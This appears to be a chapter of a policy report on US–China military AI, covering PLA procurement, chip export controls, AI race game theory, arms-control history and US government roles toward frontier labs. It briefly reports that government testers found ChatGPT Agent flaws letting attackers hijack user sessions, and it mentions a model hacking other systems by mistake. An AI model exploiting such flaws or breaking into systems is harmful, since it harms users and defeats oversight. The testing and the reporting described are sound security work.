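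Many Chinese military drones and robots advertised as using AI contain little of it. The Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), which mostly covers 2024, found that these machines generally still needed people to set fixed targets in advance, steer them or give them extensive instructions. The AI features on display at the 2024 Zhuhai airshow were either aspirational or modest tools for narrow jobs. The department has an interest in making China look dangerous, so its low assessment is fairly credible, but it is now two years old.

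US forces have used AI on thousands of targets in Iran, while China has not fought a major war since 1979. Chinese officers call the complacency of an untested army "peace disease". *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026) examines whether the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, is ready for battle, drawing on interviews with people from the United States, Taiwan, India and elsewhere who have met Chinese forces at sea, in the air and on land. *Latest Pentagon Report* (Erickson, 2026) describes the PLA as making progress towards its goals for 2027 despite extensive purges of its leaders. Combat experience does not guarantee competence, as the strike on the school at Minab showed, but it reveals mistakes that exercises miss.

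Russia is not a rival in developing AI, but it is a serious opponent on the battlefield. It has no frontier model, makes few advanced chips and depends on Chinese firms for some of the semiconductors and sensors in its weapons. Unlike China's forces, Russia's have years of experience with drones and jamming from the war in Ukraine, where they already use some autonomous drones.

### "Intelligentized" warfare

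Chinese doctrine divides military modernisation into three stages. Mechanisation gave armies engines and armour, and "informatization" connected them through networks and data. In the third stage, "intelligentization", AI analyses the data so that commanders can decide faster and strike more precisely. The PLA is still working on the second and third stages at the same time, and the DoD judges that the PLA's theory of intelligentized war is unfinished.

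The idea fits a wider Chinese theory called system destruction warfare. The PLA would try to paralyse an enemy by hitting the parts that hold its forces together, such as radars, headquarters and communication links. In a war over Taiwan, for example, it might leave most American ships afloat but blind the satellites they use to find targets. AI would help the PLA find these weak points and choose the order in which to attack them.

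In 2017 China published a plan to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon", and in 2022 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's congress that China would speed up work on unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities.

China also called for restraint in a 2021 position paper, urging countries to keep weapons under human control and to "refrain from seeking absolute military advantage" through AI. But in 2022 it proposed to the UN talks a very narrow definition of unacceptable autonomous weapons. A weapon would have to be lethal, act with no human involvement, be impossible to stop, kill indiscriminately and keep evolving by itself. Hardly any army would want a weapon it could not stop, so a ban based on this definition would not constrain China.

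### What the PLA is trying to buy

The best public evidence on Chinese military AI comes from the PLA's requests to suppliers. *China’s Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. Some were very specific, such as one for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Many others were for ways to detect American ships and submarines or to counter satellites, which fits the theory of system destruction. The PLA also requested deepfakes and tools that predict unrest from news and social media.

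Most of the budgets were small, and suppliers often had three to six months to deliver. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA is trying many things cheaply and expects some to fail. The PLA is also looking for suppliers beyond its state-owned arms makers. In a separate study, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University found that nearly three quarters of 338 suppliers of military AI reported no state ownership.

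The PLA seems especially keen on software that advises commanders, partly because it doubts its officers' abilities. Chinese military newspapers have complained for years about the "five incapables", meaning officers who can't judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. Software could help such officers, but those who can't judge a situation are also poorly equipped to notice the software's errors.

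Later requests name commercial language models. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes a March 2025 notice for a cyber training range in which DeepSeek would help with "intelligent attack". Two months later, a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which it could not legally import, to run DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. Nvidia's then chief executive, Jensen Huang, had argued that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips. The notices show that parts of the PLA want them anyway, but sixteen chips are very few, and McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge they can't tell how widely the PLA uses such hardware.

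A request shows that somebody wanted a product, but not that a supplier delivered it or that it worked. The requests exclude classified projects and major weapons. The count of 9,000 also includes much that few people would call AI, such as virtual reality and data collection. The requests are no longer online, so other researchers can't easily check them. The House committees' investigation has the same limits. According to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), it cited similar notices but identified no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. A Chinese analyst relying only on Pentagon tenders would likewise see many plans but wouldn't learn that soldiers had to retrain Maven's detectors overnight in 2022.

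### How the export controls work

Under export controls, a company needs a government licence to sell or supply certain technology to certain customers. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has controlled advanced AI chips since October 2022. It classifies them mainly by total processing performance, which is roughly how many trillion operations a chip does each second multiplied by the number of bits in each value it handles. Nvidia's H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of about 15,800, more than three times the main threshold of 4,800. The rules also cover chips made abroad with American technology, such as Nvidia's, which are made in Taiwan.

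The rules for sales to China itself have loosened. Since January 2026, BIS has reviewed applications to sell the H200, an improved H100, case by case instead of normally refusing them, according to the newsletter AI Central. The H200 belongs to Nvidia's previous generation of chips, but the Institute for Progress, a think tank, found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented AI chip clusters in December 2025 mainly used that generation.

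Until November a Chinese company could also avoid the controls by renting. A data centre in Malaysia could buy Nvidia chips and let a Chinese lab use them over the internet. The lab could then train a model on chips that it was not allowed to import, because no chip had gone to China. The new rule, which took effect on 19 November, is meant to stop this. BIS (2026) stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, it made three main changes:

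- Anyone supplying covered chips, anywhere in the world, needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.
- Sales of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence, because of the risk that buyers will pass them on. Most sales to American companies there are exempt.
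- BIS formally withdrew most of a January 2025 rule that would have set up worldwide licensing, including its controls on model weights.

"Significant" means a total score above 12 million, equivalent to about 760 H100s. DeepSeek and its parent company had stockpiled about 50,000 chips of that generation, according to the Department of War, so a lab could not train a leading model below the threshold. Connected data centres count together, so a provider cannot avoid the threshold by splitting the work between buildings. Providers that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

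Enforcement will be difficult because the licence requirement depends on what the supplier knows, and a customer can hide its owner behind a shell company. Huawei used shell companies to obtain about two million chip dies, the bare processors inside a finished chip, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. On 23 November, after months of delay, the Commerce Department put trade restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers.

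### Do the controls work?

The new rule is too recent to have measurable results. Moonshot reportedly expects longer delays between its major releases if it loses overseas access to Nvidia chips. The company has a reason to exaggerate the harm, but the prediction is plausible for a lab that trains large models and has no comparable supply of chips in China.

A rough calculation suggests how much a shortage of chips should slow a country down. If the computing power behind the best models grows fourfold each year and nothing else differs, a country with *r* times less of it would be log *r* ÷ log 4 years behind. A sixfold gap would put it 15 to 16 months behind, and a twelvefold gap would add another six months. The actual lag has averaged only seven months, so Chinese labs are getting more from their chips than this calculation predicts. Distillation is one likely reason, and efficiency is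 another. Kyle Chan, who testified to Congress in April, described efficiency as a main focus of Chinese labs because they have so few chips.

The main objection to the export controls is that they push China to build its own chip industry. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reports that Chinese suppliers had more than half of China's AI chip market by July 2026. *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (TechNode, 2026) gives similar figures for the first half of the year. *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (Hale, 2026) covers a report that the restrictions helped Chinese companies fix weak points in their supply chains. AI Central adds that Washington's repeated policy reversals taught Chinese planners never to rely on American supply.

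Market share is weak evidence that export controls have strengthened China's chip industry. If a country buys 50 American chips and 50 of its own, and a ban then halves the American sales, its own chips' share rises from half to two thirds even though it buys no more of them. China also set up its first national chip fund in 2014, eight years before the controls on AI chips, and it still discourages its labs from using foreign chips that the US would let them buy. Somala and Bye think Huawei will improve a lot by 2030 but is unlikely to catch Nvidia, because export controls restrict its most important ways of expanding production.

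Rhodium Group estimated how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese firms under two policies:

| US policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let Chinese firms rent through American cloud companies | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict controls on chips, rental and smuggling | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Strict controls look better in every column, but this assumes that the policy doesn't affect how fast Chinese chipmaking grows. If the critics are right, growth would be fast under strict controls and slow under looser ones, and the gap in 2030 would be fivefold under either policy. Even then, strict controls would give the United States a larger lead before 2030, so the case for them depends on how much those earlier years matter.

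### Inventing a technology and spreading it

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding would put less weight on a lead of months. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that the countries that gain most from a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, are those that spread it throughout the economy, which takes decades. Germany led in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but in his account the United States overtook Britain by spreading machine tools and standard parts across many industries, with the help of many ordinary engineers. Ding and Allan Dafoe argue in *Engines of Power* (2023) that electricity likewise changed war through many separate uses, which favoured countries with a broad base of industry and skills.

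Some of the comparison with China supports this. The United States invents the best models, yet the House committees found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy because they are cheap and nearly as good. China's government wants AI agents and smart devices to reach 70% adoption by 2027, and its factories install far more robots than American ones. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that open models reinforce China's industrial dominance. But the 70% figure is only a target, and Ding himself has argued that China is much better at producing new technology than at spreading it. Goujon and colleagues rate the United States and its allies as dominant in cloud computing and digital services, which offices need to use AI. Export controls on chips also slow adoption as well as invention, because every user's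 request needs computing power.

The US military also seems to be ahead in adoption. More than half of the DoD's workforce has tried GenAI.mil, while the PLA's records list thousands of small experiments but no user numbers. The lead could disappear if the DoD were slow to install new models. If Chinese models are seven months behind and a PLA supplier needs three to six months to deliver, the PLA's newest software will be 10 to 13 months behind the best American models. US forces that took a year to install a new model would therefore have no real advantage from the American lead in developing them.

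Ding's argument applies best to logistics, maintenance and staff work, where the benefit comes from thousands of people changing how they do their jobs. It applies much less well to code-breaking and finding software flaws, because a few specialists with the best model might read an opponent's messages for months before the opponent had anything comparable.

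## Why rivalry speeds up development, and when it need not

If a few months' lead in AI could let one country read another's secret messages, both countries have a reason to hurry. Some American officials and technologists go further and argue that the United States must race China to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost all mental work. Whether a race makes sense depends on how bad it would be if the rival won, how dangerous hurrying is, and whether each side could tell if the other had slowed down.

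### Four premises

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in 2024. The argument needs four premises:

1. Superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage.
2. A rival will build it if the United States doesn't.
3. The first country to build it will stay ahead.
4. A country that slows down alone gives up its lead.

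The claim about military advantage depends on the most demanding conditions. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) points out that the advantage would be decisive only if AI improved in a sudden leap and could stop a nuclear power from retaliating. To do that, it would have to find nearly every submarine and mobile launcher, or run a missile defence that let almost nothing through. Analysts disagree about whether even superintelligence could do this. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat it. Today's AI offers little evidence of a decisive advantage, since Maven helped US forces strike thousands of targets in Iran without ending the war.

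It is also unclear whether China is racing to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", and they add that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry. But Chinese labs are only months behind American ones, so China could join a race quickly if it believed the United States had started one.

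A lead would last only if AI helped the leader make research advances faster than rivals could copy them. So far, Chinese labs have stayed close behind, partly by learning from American models.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expresses the fourth premise as a formula in which a country's security is its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so a country that pauses alone always loses security. However, the formula leaves out the danger of an accident. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, finds that a leader who stops loses ground more slowly than one might expect. In Gan's example, the follower starts six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's discoveries. Once the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy, so it needs 12 months to catch up. The numbers are illustrative, but the example suggests that a leader could pause briefly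 without losing its lead.

### The security dilemma

Two countries can end up in a race that neither wants. In a security dilemma, the steps one country takes to defend itself make the other feel less safe. The second country arms in response, which looks to the first like proof of hostile intent, and both spend more without becoming safer.

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. The second condition often holds for AI. A model that helps Americans find and repair flaws in their software can find the same flaws in software that China uses. Even a missile shield can look threatening, because a country that could block retaliation would have less to fear from striking first.

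AI is also harder to count than aircraft or missiles, and tests of its abilities are imprecise. Rendall and colleagues warn that two governments could therefore judge the balance of power differently and both enter a war expecting to win. Ambitious statements add to the alarm. Dario Amodei wrote in 2024 that a coalition of democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Katzke and Futerman think such language gives China and Russia clear reason to worry.

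### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of such a race. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so caution slows a team down. The winner succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

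In the model, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a tiny cut in a team's safety raises its chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by *μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and then the cut only adds risk. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), and teams choose full safety if this value is 1 or more.

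With two teams, *μ* = 1 and enmity *e* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of *s* = 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. If the two teams halve their enmity, they choose full safety and the chance of disaster falls to zero.

### A worked game

A simpler game shows the role of trust. Two equally matched countries each choose to be careful or to go fast. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time, but a fast country beats a careful one 80% of the time. A fast winner has a 25% chance of causing a disaster, and a careful winner has a 5% chance. The outcomes have the same values as in the model above.

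If a fast country faces a careful one and *e* = 1, its expected payoff is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60. With *e* = 0.2, it also gains when the rival wins safely, so its expected payoff rises to 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.752.

| Enmity | Own choice | Payoff if the rival is careful | Payoff if the rival is fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1 | Careful | 0.475 | 0.19 |
| *e* = 1 | Fast | 0.60 | 0.375 |
| *e* = 0.2 | Careful | 0.855 | 0.67 |
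| *e* = 0.2 | Fast | 0.752 | 0.675 |

At *e* = 1, each country does better by going fast, whatever its rival does. Both therefore go fast and get 0.375 each, although each would get 0.475 if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise alone can't solve it because each side gains by breaking its word. Experts gave Fortune (2026) a similar explanation for a July letter in which staff at AI companies asked the government to step in. The experts said that a company that slows down alone risks losing ground to less cautious rivals.

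At *e* = 0.2, a country has no reason to speed up if both are careful, and only a slight reason to stay fast if both are fast (0.675, against 0.67 for slowing down). The best choice in this "trust dilemma" therefore depends on what each country expects of the other. A country does better to be careful if it sees even a 5% chance that its rival will be. At *e* = 0.5 that chance would have to be at least 81%, and above about *e* = 0.56 going fast is always better.

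Beliefs about the danger matter as much as enmity. If a fast winner had only a 10% chance of disaster, going fast would be the better choice even at *e* = 0.2. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a similar result in a much richer model of two companies. The companies race when the risk of disaster is low and hold back when it is high, and in between either outcome can be stable.

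Verification can help even when enmity is at its maximum. Suppose both countries promise to be careful, and each will speed up as soon as it catches the other cheating. A cheater gets 0.60 if it escapes notice, but only 0.375 if its rival catches it in time to race on equal terms. A country that keeps the promise gets 0.475, which is better than the average result of cheating as long as the chance of being caught in time is above 56%. Inspectors can therefore miss much of the cheating and still deter it, but they have to detect it before the cheater has won.

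### When it is dangerous to know more

Knowing more about a rival does not always make a race safer. Armstrong and colleagues compared three situations, and for two teams with *μ* = 1 their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | *e* = 1 | *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 67% | 42% |

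A team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. In this model the more capable team always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager added luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), so a weaker state sometimes wins. They found that the race is usually safer when states know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own, because states that discover a wide gap compete less. The exception is a race where a small lead almost guarantees victory, which is how many supporters of racing describe the race to superintelligence.

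An experiment suggests that competitors who fall behind are a particular worry. Pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe development and unsafe development, which was faster but built up a risk of at most 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*). The planned comparison of these risk levels did not show the expected effect, but participants who fell behind turned to unsafe development. This is a reason to doubt that warnings alone would restrain a country that is losing, although governments may behave differently from players in a short game.

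### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that the premises used to justify a race to superintelligence also imply that the race is dangerous. If superintelligence would let the United States overpower China, China has a reason to attack American data centres before it is built. An advance sudden enough to be decisive would leave very little time to learn how to control the system. The few people in charge of the system could use it to overpower the rest of the American government as well as foreign armies.

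They see three ways to avoid the danger of war, none of them good. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would not need to race. The United States might try to hide its project, but the data centres would be too large to conceal. Or China might think it could win, but then the race would be close and leave no time for safety. Spying creates a similar problem. If China can steal the technology, the American lead disappears, and if it can't, it has more reason to attack.

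They conclude that countries face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a country that races alone gets 2 and its rival 0. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will. But this result depends on the low value given to racing alone. A government that expected to win safely and dominate its rival might value racing alone at more than 10, and it would then race whatever the other side did.

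The argument is strong against a race for total military dominance, but the DoD is pursuing something closer to a useful lead in code-breaking or targeting. The argument is weaker there, because China would hardly risk a nuclear war to prevent such a lead.

Supporters of racing can also reply that nuclear deterrence would protect American data centres from attack. They may well be right, and even Rendall and colleagues, who oppose racing, find it hard to imagine either country going to war over a rival's seemingly harmless research. But unless AI can defeat deterrence, deterrence that reliable should also protect the United States from a China with better AI, so a race seems less necessary.

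A better reply is that losing could be terrible. Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent, and argued that a "healthy lead" would let the United States spend some of its extra time on safety. That would require leaders who are willing to use the time that way, and Hegseth's January 2026 strategy, which puts speed first, suggests that the DoD's leaders would not.

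### The bomb, the missile gap and the treaties

The United States has misjudged rivals' progress before. It built the atomic bomb partly because it did not know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail. Allied investigators found in late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near a weapon, but the project went on. Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left it on grounds of conscience.

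The "missile gap" was a similar mistake. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, American intelligence projected that the Soviets could have hundreds of long-range missiles by the early 1960s. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted of missiles he did not have, and the US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, gave some of the highest estimates. By September 1961, satellite pictures had brought the American estimate down to 10 to 25 launchers, fewer than the United States had.

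In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, a leader that discovers such a wide gap has less need to compete. The United States instead went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and by the early 1970s the Soviet Union had built more land-based missiles than the Americans. The race continued after better information ended the false alarm, because both countries already had plans and factories for more missiles, and military services that wanted them.

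The two countries did later agree on limits. In 1972 they restricted missile defences and froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles, which satellites could count. But they put several warheads on each missile, and the number of long-range warheads on both sides more than doubled during the 1970s. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles went further, and the two sides destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and inspected each other's bases. The 1972 convention against biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union violated it with a huge secret programme.

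This record is evidence that bitter enemies can show restraint when each can verify what the other is doing, but it does not show that the restraint lasts. The United States left the missile-defence treaty in 2002 and, after accusing Russia of violations, the intermediate-range treaty in 2019. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026.

### What inspectors could check

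The largest data centres are as visible to satellites as missile silos, but satellite images don't show whether the chips inside are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. To check, inspectors would need access to the buildings, and what they learned might help their own country's spies or hackers. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman see this conflict between openness and security as the main reason arms control is rare. Katzke and Futerman think countries could reduce the problem by keeping the largest training centres separate from military computers.

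Some researchers are more optimistic than others about how soon such checks could work. *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that countries could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. The *Summary* (2026) from MIRI, a research institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, warns that today's chips may not be secure enough against a determined state and that tests of what a model can do are still immature. These views are compatible, because counting and monitoring chips is easier than judging how dangerous a model is.

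Any agreement would also get harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that more people could break the rules as the computing power needed for dangerous AI falls. Limits on chips would encourage labs to get more out of each one, just as limits on launchers encouraged both sides to add warheads.

Gan describes a related problem with a pause that lets countries keep installing chips. If computing power doubles every six months, the follower in Gan's example would need 12 months to catch up with a halted leader if it cheated at the start of the pause, but under six months if it cheated after two years. The leader would therefore have less time to notice cheating and respond as the pause went on, and the agreement would stop being worth its cost after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend that to about 32 months, so cheaper inspections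 are worth developing before anyone signs an agreement.

Faster monitoring does not always help at first. In the model of two rival companies in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), slow monitoring can keep both racing until disaster strikes. When trust is moderate, somewhat faster monitoring can tempt each company to wait for the other to stop first. But very fast monitoring makes it safe to stop. A fixed date for both sides to stop would probably reduce the temptation to wait.

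A leader could also reward a rival for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the country that is behind gives up one dangerous kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a deal can hold without an outside enforcer, since the leader can stop sharing if its rival cheats. The United States would find such a deal difficult because it currently tries to keep its best AI technology from China.

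In September 2026 the US and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). In November Trump and Xi agreed that people should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). That promise would be very hard to check. A limit on the largest data centres would be a better first agreement, because each country could at least see the other's buildings.

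## The government's growing part in advanced AI development

Private companies own nearly all of the largest American data centres, so the United States could keep a promise to limit those data centres only by controlling the companies. In early December 2026 its control over them was still loose. Officials buy frontier models, test some before release and help to guard them, mostly with the companies' consent. The government has much stronger powers, but it has threatened to use them more often than it has done so.

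| Role | Main basis | Can a company refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Contracts | Yes, but the DoD labelled Anthropic a risk after it did |
| Tester | Voluntary agreements and an executive order of 2 June 2026 | Yes |
| Security partner | Presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 | Yes |
| Supplier of computing power | Funding from Congress and the Genesis Mission | Yes |
| Regulator | Laws on trade, consumer protection and computer crime | No, but few of these laws deal with frontier models directly |
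| Power to compel | Defense Production Act of 1950 | Only on narrow grounds |
| Owner | Purchase of shares, or an act of Congress | Yes for a purchase, no for an act of Congress |

### Customer and tester

The government has tightened the terms on which it buys AI. In June the White House ordered national security agencies to ensure that no company can block or disable an AI system they depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, though they can grant exceptions for up to a year. OpenAI says its filters can block a request when the DoD uses its model, which appears to conflict with the rule against blocking.

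The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation is the government's main civilian tester of AI models. In August 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute, it signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, which let its staff examine new models before and after release. In 2025 they found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a model that operates a web browser, and showed that an attacker could use them to take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI's engineers had thought nobody could exploit the flaws, and fixed them within one business day. This is good evidence that outside testers catch problems a developer misses, but the centre cannot delay a release.

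*National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024) made this centre the companies' main contact for voluntary testing. Trump rescinded that memorandum in June 2026 and gave the NSA the lead in cyber testing. Under the White House's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the NSA runs classified tests, and its director decides when a model is good enough at hacking to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not create a licensing requirement or a compulsory check.

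A 30-day wait would do a company little harm. American models lead Chinese ones by about seven months on average, so even a compulsory test of that length would use up only about a seventh of that lead, and less if the company did its own testing at the same time.

Putting the NSA in charge is more debatable. Its hackers are among the best in the world, and they can test a model against flaws that no civilian tester knows about. But the NSA also breaks into foreign networks, so it would probably want to use a model that it judges dangerous. It would have this new tool for finding flaws up to 30 days before most defenders did. The order allows for limits on how the government uses a model during this time, and companies would be wise to insist on them. The tests also cover only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

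Officials had until 1 August to design this scheme. On 5 August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the White House and AI companies were working on secret safety measures. Lawmakers attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy, while the companies suggested ways to avoid interruptions to federal contracts. Secrecy is reasonable for details that would help a hacker, but it leaves the public unable to judge whether the measures are any good.

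### Security partner and supplier of computing power

Anyone who copies a model's weights gets the model without paying to train it. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up a terabyte, which an ordinary one-gigabit connection can carry in just over two hours. If the servers could send out only a megabyte a second, the theft would take more than 11 days, and security staff would have a much better chance of noticing it. In 2024 Sella Nevo and colleagues at the RAND Corporation described five levels of security for weights. They judged that companies would probably need government help to reach the highest, which is meant to stop the most capable states.

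The June memorandum requires the DoD, the Energy Department, the director of national intelligence and the NSA to set up partnerships with willing companies by 3 October. The agencies can share intelligence on threats, stage mock attacks, help to vet staff and protect data centres, and help companies stop rivals from distilling their models. A separate clearinghouse, ordered for early July, is meant to coordinate the search for software flaws so that companies and agencies don't duplicate work, and to get patches out in a sensible order. Helping companies with security is probably the easiest of the government's roles to defend, because the companies want their weights protected too. Vetting staff is harder to defend because it could give intelligence agencies a say in whom a private company employs.

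The government also has computers and data of its own. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission with an order that compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. The Energy Department is to link the supercomputers, scientific data and automated equipment of its 17 national laboratories, and use them to train models and agents for research. The mission is meant to speed up work on subjects such as fusion and new materials, not to build a government rival to Claude or ChatGPT. In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Nvidia. The department had until 21 August 2026 to try to demonstrate the system on at least one scientific problem. The June memorandum added national security work to the mission.

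In some fields, the government's knowledge is more useful than its computers. The Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency helped Anthropic build a filter that detects dangerous questions about nuclear weapons. In early tests, the filter classified 96% of conversations correctly. A private company would struggle to build such a filter alone, because it isn't allowed to know many of the facts that make a question dangerous.

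The government is a small supplier of computing power. The Energy Department's Argonne laboratory plans a machine with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and the DoD has asked for $46 billion for AI computing, which Congress seems unlikely to approve in full. Early in 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned about $650 billion of capital spending for the year, most of it on data centres. Even the full $46 billion would be about 7% of that. The government can more easily provide land, and in July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites where companies could build data centres.

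### Regulation, compulsion and ownership

Companies need no federal licence to train or release a frontier model at home, although export controls limit where they can send the chips. The main national safety rules are voluntary. On 29 September 2026 leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI of every kind, including ordinary chatbots.) According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies agreed to four layers of checks:

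- controls that monitor a model's dangerous abilities and stop it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that makes sure these controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems

Microsoft and Amazon, whose isolated clouds serve the government, did not sign.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord may also have a little legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive their customers. That might include a company that publicly promised an outside audit and never had one. But the FTC would have to show that the broken promise mattered to customers, and few people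 choose a chatbot based on who audits it.

Criminal law is a worse fit. The June order directs prosecutors to give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. But the main computer-crime law generally requires intent, so it probably wouldn't apply to a company whose test model got into someone else's system by mistake.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed a binding rule that would make companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). This information would be useful because AI could improve much faster once it does most of the AI research, and officials now depend largely on what companies choose to tell them.

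The Defense Production Act, passed during the Korean War, lets the president make companies put defence orders ahead of other work and lets officials demand information from an industry. President Biden used the second power in October 2023, when he ordered developers to report their largest training runs, their safety test results and how they protected their model weights. Trump revoked that order in January 2025. In February 2026 Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic but designated the company a supply chain risk instead.

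It's unclear whether the threat would have worked. Under Commerce Department rules, a company can normally reject a priority order if the buyer won't accept its regular terms of sale, or if it doesn't supply the item. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was a regular term, and that a Claude retrained to refuse less was a product it didn't sell. But the department can override these exceptions, and no court appears to have decided how the Act applies to an AI model. The Act suits hardware much better. For example, the government could use a priority order to move its own data centre to the front of Nvidia's queue. Most of the Act's powers lapse unless Congress renews them.

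The government does not own a frontier lab, though it has begun to buy shares in companies it considers strategic, including about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. The government would almost certainly need an act of Congress to take over an unwilling company. President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 to prevent a wartime strike, and within two months the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so. The Constitution also requires fair compensation, which for a leading lab would be at least hundreds of billions of dollars.

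### The Super Intelligence Force

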